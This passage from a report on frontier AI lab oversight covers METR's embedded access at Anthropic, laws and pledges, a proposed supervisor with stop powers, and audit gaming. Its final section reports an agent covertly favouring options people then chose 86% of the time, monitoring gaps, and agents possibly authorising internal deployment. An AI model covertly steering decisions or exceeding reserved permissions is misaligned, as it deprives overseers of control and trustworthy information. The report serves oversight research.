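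The same assessment led to a disagreement about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In an amended prospectus on 2 November, the company said it might soon reach the point that the policy defines as dramatic acceleration due to AI. After METR's assessment appeared three days later, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed that point already (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra can publish her reading of the policy, but Anthropic decides how to apply it.

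### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators at Anthropic permanent access like that of employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members received company hardware, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. OpenAI's version was still only a promise, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a mid-October summary of a TechCrunch report.

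The publication terms look much better than those of the November assessment. METR may report on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. McCandlish said that the November assessment began earlier and was separate, so its heavy redactions are not evidence of how the new terms work.

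Only some evaluators at Anthropic have these rights. UA.News describes three tiers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. A rater who credits a company for "independent evaluation" should therefore check whether the evaluator could have published a bad result.

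Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes an objection from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice behind them. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time, or 5,000 for each METR evaluator. Six people could not follow all that work, but they could closely follow the company's few major release decisions if they concentrated on them.

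Rosenbacke and colleagues object to the comparison for different reasons. A bank does not pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. They wrote before Anthropic announced the details. METR takes no fee, which partly answers their point about money, but it has no power to give orders.

### Laws and pledges

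The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest among current rules to requiring internal audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 requires companies that sign to define and document who is responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Companies choose the assessors, who may be their own employees. The commitment also has provisions on risk culture, which an auditor could check with a confidential staff survey.

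In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what companies must disclose about internal deployment. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. California's SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, covers independent verification organisations. Audits will reveal little about who has authority over releases unless auditors can interview the people involved and read the objections.

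The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. In Anthropic's account, the companies promised to work with outside auditors "or evaluators", which could mean anything from a full audit to a narrow test of one model. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, but it had promised embedded evaluators before signing it.

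Rosenbacke and colleagues found no AI laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Two bills in the House of Representatives would give the government that kind of power. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Both bills date from July 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

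### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each laboratory who could halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox.

All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the laboratory's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. An emergency stop would be short, and only the independent body could extend it. The laboratory would have a right to a fast appeal but could not dismiss the supervisor. This could begin without a new law, because a laboratory could grant these powers by contract.

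If the invented company had signed a contract with the same cyberattack limit as its safety framework, the supervisor could have delayed the launch until the safeguards were ready.

One objection is that a supervisor would learn confidential information about weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Even a public chart of who holds which powers would reveal whom to pressure. The proposal would make the existence and outcome of each decision public and leave the evidence with the supervisor. Gomez and colleagues suggest further safeguards for audits, such as isolated rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. These measures reduce leaks, but the public would again have to trust someone whose evidence it can't see.

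A supervisor may also grow too close to the company it oversees, because it would depend on that company for information and the people qualified to do the job have often worked for an AI company or hope to. Fixed terms and a waiting period before moving between the supervisor and a company would help, but they would not make a timid supervisor use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. The proposal therefore requires supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that others can review them.

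The competitive disadvantage is harder to deal with, because a laboratory that accepts a stop on its own could lose years of work while its rivals continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, which protects the first to sign but lets reluctant companies delay the arrangement. A laboratory could also withdraw from the contract, or move the work abroad, when a stop became expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract will bind only willing companies and that lasting oversight needs legislation. Smaller developers would have more trouble with the fixed costs, even if they shared a supervisor.

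Finally, an outside supervisor could blur responsibility. If it can stop a release, executives may assume they have permission for any release it doesn't stop, and after an accident each side could blame the other. The proposal keeps a named decision owner at the company and requires the supervisor to give reasons too. The contract should also state that the supervisor's silence is not approval. Gomez and colleagues warn of similar confusion when employees and outside specialists share an audit without agreeing who owns the findings.

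Rosenbacke and colleagues rely heavily on the example of banking, where supervision has lasted for a century without destroying the industry. They admit that their models of oversight come from fields that move more slowly than AI, where people could mostly describe the risks in advance and often undo the harm.

### How companies could game the records

To catch a company that logs objections only after a launch, an auditor should compare each entry's timestamp in the original system with the time the engineer opened access to the model, and search messages for earlier traces of the objection. For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to keep the raw logs.

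Naming a decision owner can also mislead. Suppose the invented company put the evaluation leader's name on the release approval after the chief executive had already set the date. The company could then present her to outsiders as the decision owner and blame her if the launch went wrong. An auditor could ask which launches she had refused in the past year and whether they went ahead anyway.

Staff and managers may move difficult conversations to telephone calls or disappearing messages, which leave no record to audit. A company could also try to keep a safety dispute out of a published report by having its lawyers handle it, if its terms resemble Anthropic's, which let Anthropic ask METR to remove legally privileged material from its reports. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and METR could at least disclose that it had removed privileged material.

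An auditor can estimate how many concerns are missing from the log by comparing it with confidential interviews. Biologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose the log contains 10 concerns from the past year, and interviews with a random sample of staff turn up 12, of which 4 are also in the log. The interviews turned up 40% of the logged concerns. If they also turned up 40% of the unlogged ones, there were 12/0.4 = 30 concerns in total, and 20 of them are missing from the log. The estimate will be too low if people who are afraid to use the log are also afraid to talk to the interviewer.

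Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A laboratory could distort these figures by starting to time the build late, or by defining the check so narrowly that it ends early. To prevent this, they would have the supervisor time both, and have the independent body define what counts as a completed check before the check begins.

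### Decisions that AI agents make or shape

An auditor learns less from a signature when the person who signed relied on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers are handing three parts of AI research to agents: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Developers have handed over decision-making the least, and people still set the broad direction and approve the most important steps. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that people were in control of Anthropic's research, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

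Anthropic's review of its agents' work is largely automated. Monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, people reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks to clear them, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency. Agents also summarise and analyse the results of safety tests, so they can influence a release decision before any person considers it.

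The informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model can now be an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their agent secretly favoured. Measuring the agent's influence requires comparing that figure with how often people would have chosen the same option without it.

Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre to set common rules for what companies disclose about this, and independent examiners to check the answers. Their main proposals are:

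| What outsiders need to know | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|
| Whether people catch what the monitors miss | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both |
| How quickly people react | Time from an agent's action to a flag, then to human review, then to a fix |
| How far agents direct the research | Level of automation, from 0 to 5, for each type of task; computing power that agents can use without approval |
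| Which decisions need a person | A list, which might include large training runs and internal deployments |
| Whether people judge for themselves | Share of planted bad proposals that they reject |
| Whether the limits hold | Every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people |

Published reaction times are already informative. In an incident OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If OpenAI's 30-minute emergency rule covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

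There is also a precedent for planting flaws. US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The method suits code changes better than releases because companies make many more code changes. If executives rejected 18 of 20 planted release proposals, their true rejection rate would still be uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. Few companies make 20 major release decisions a year, so 20 fakes would soon make executives suspicious. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that people who suspect a test behave differently, which probably makes the results look too good. They work for Apollo Research, which tests AI companies' monitors and could gain work from such a standard.

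The list of decisions reserved for humans would be the easiest thing for a company to disclose, because it reveals no technical secrets. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not announced which ones. The list should include internal deployment, since an agent that could authorise it could put other agents to work without adequate safeguards. At the invented company, an agent that inherited the head of research's permissions could authorise internal deployment without asking anyone.
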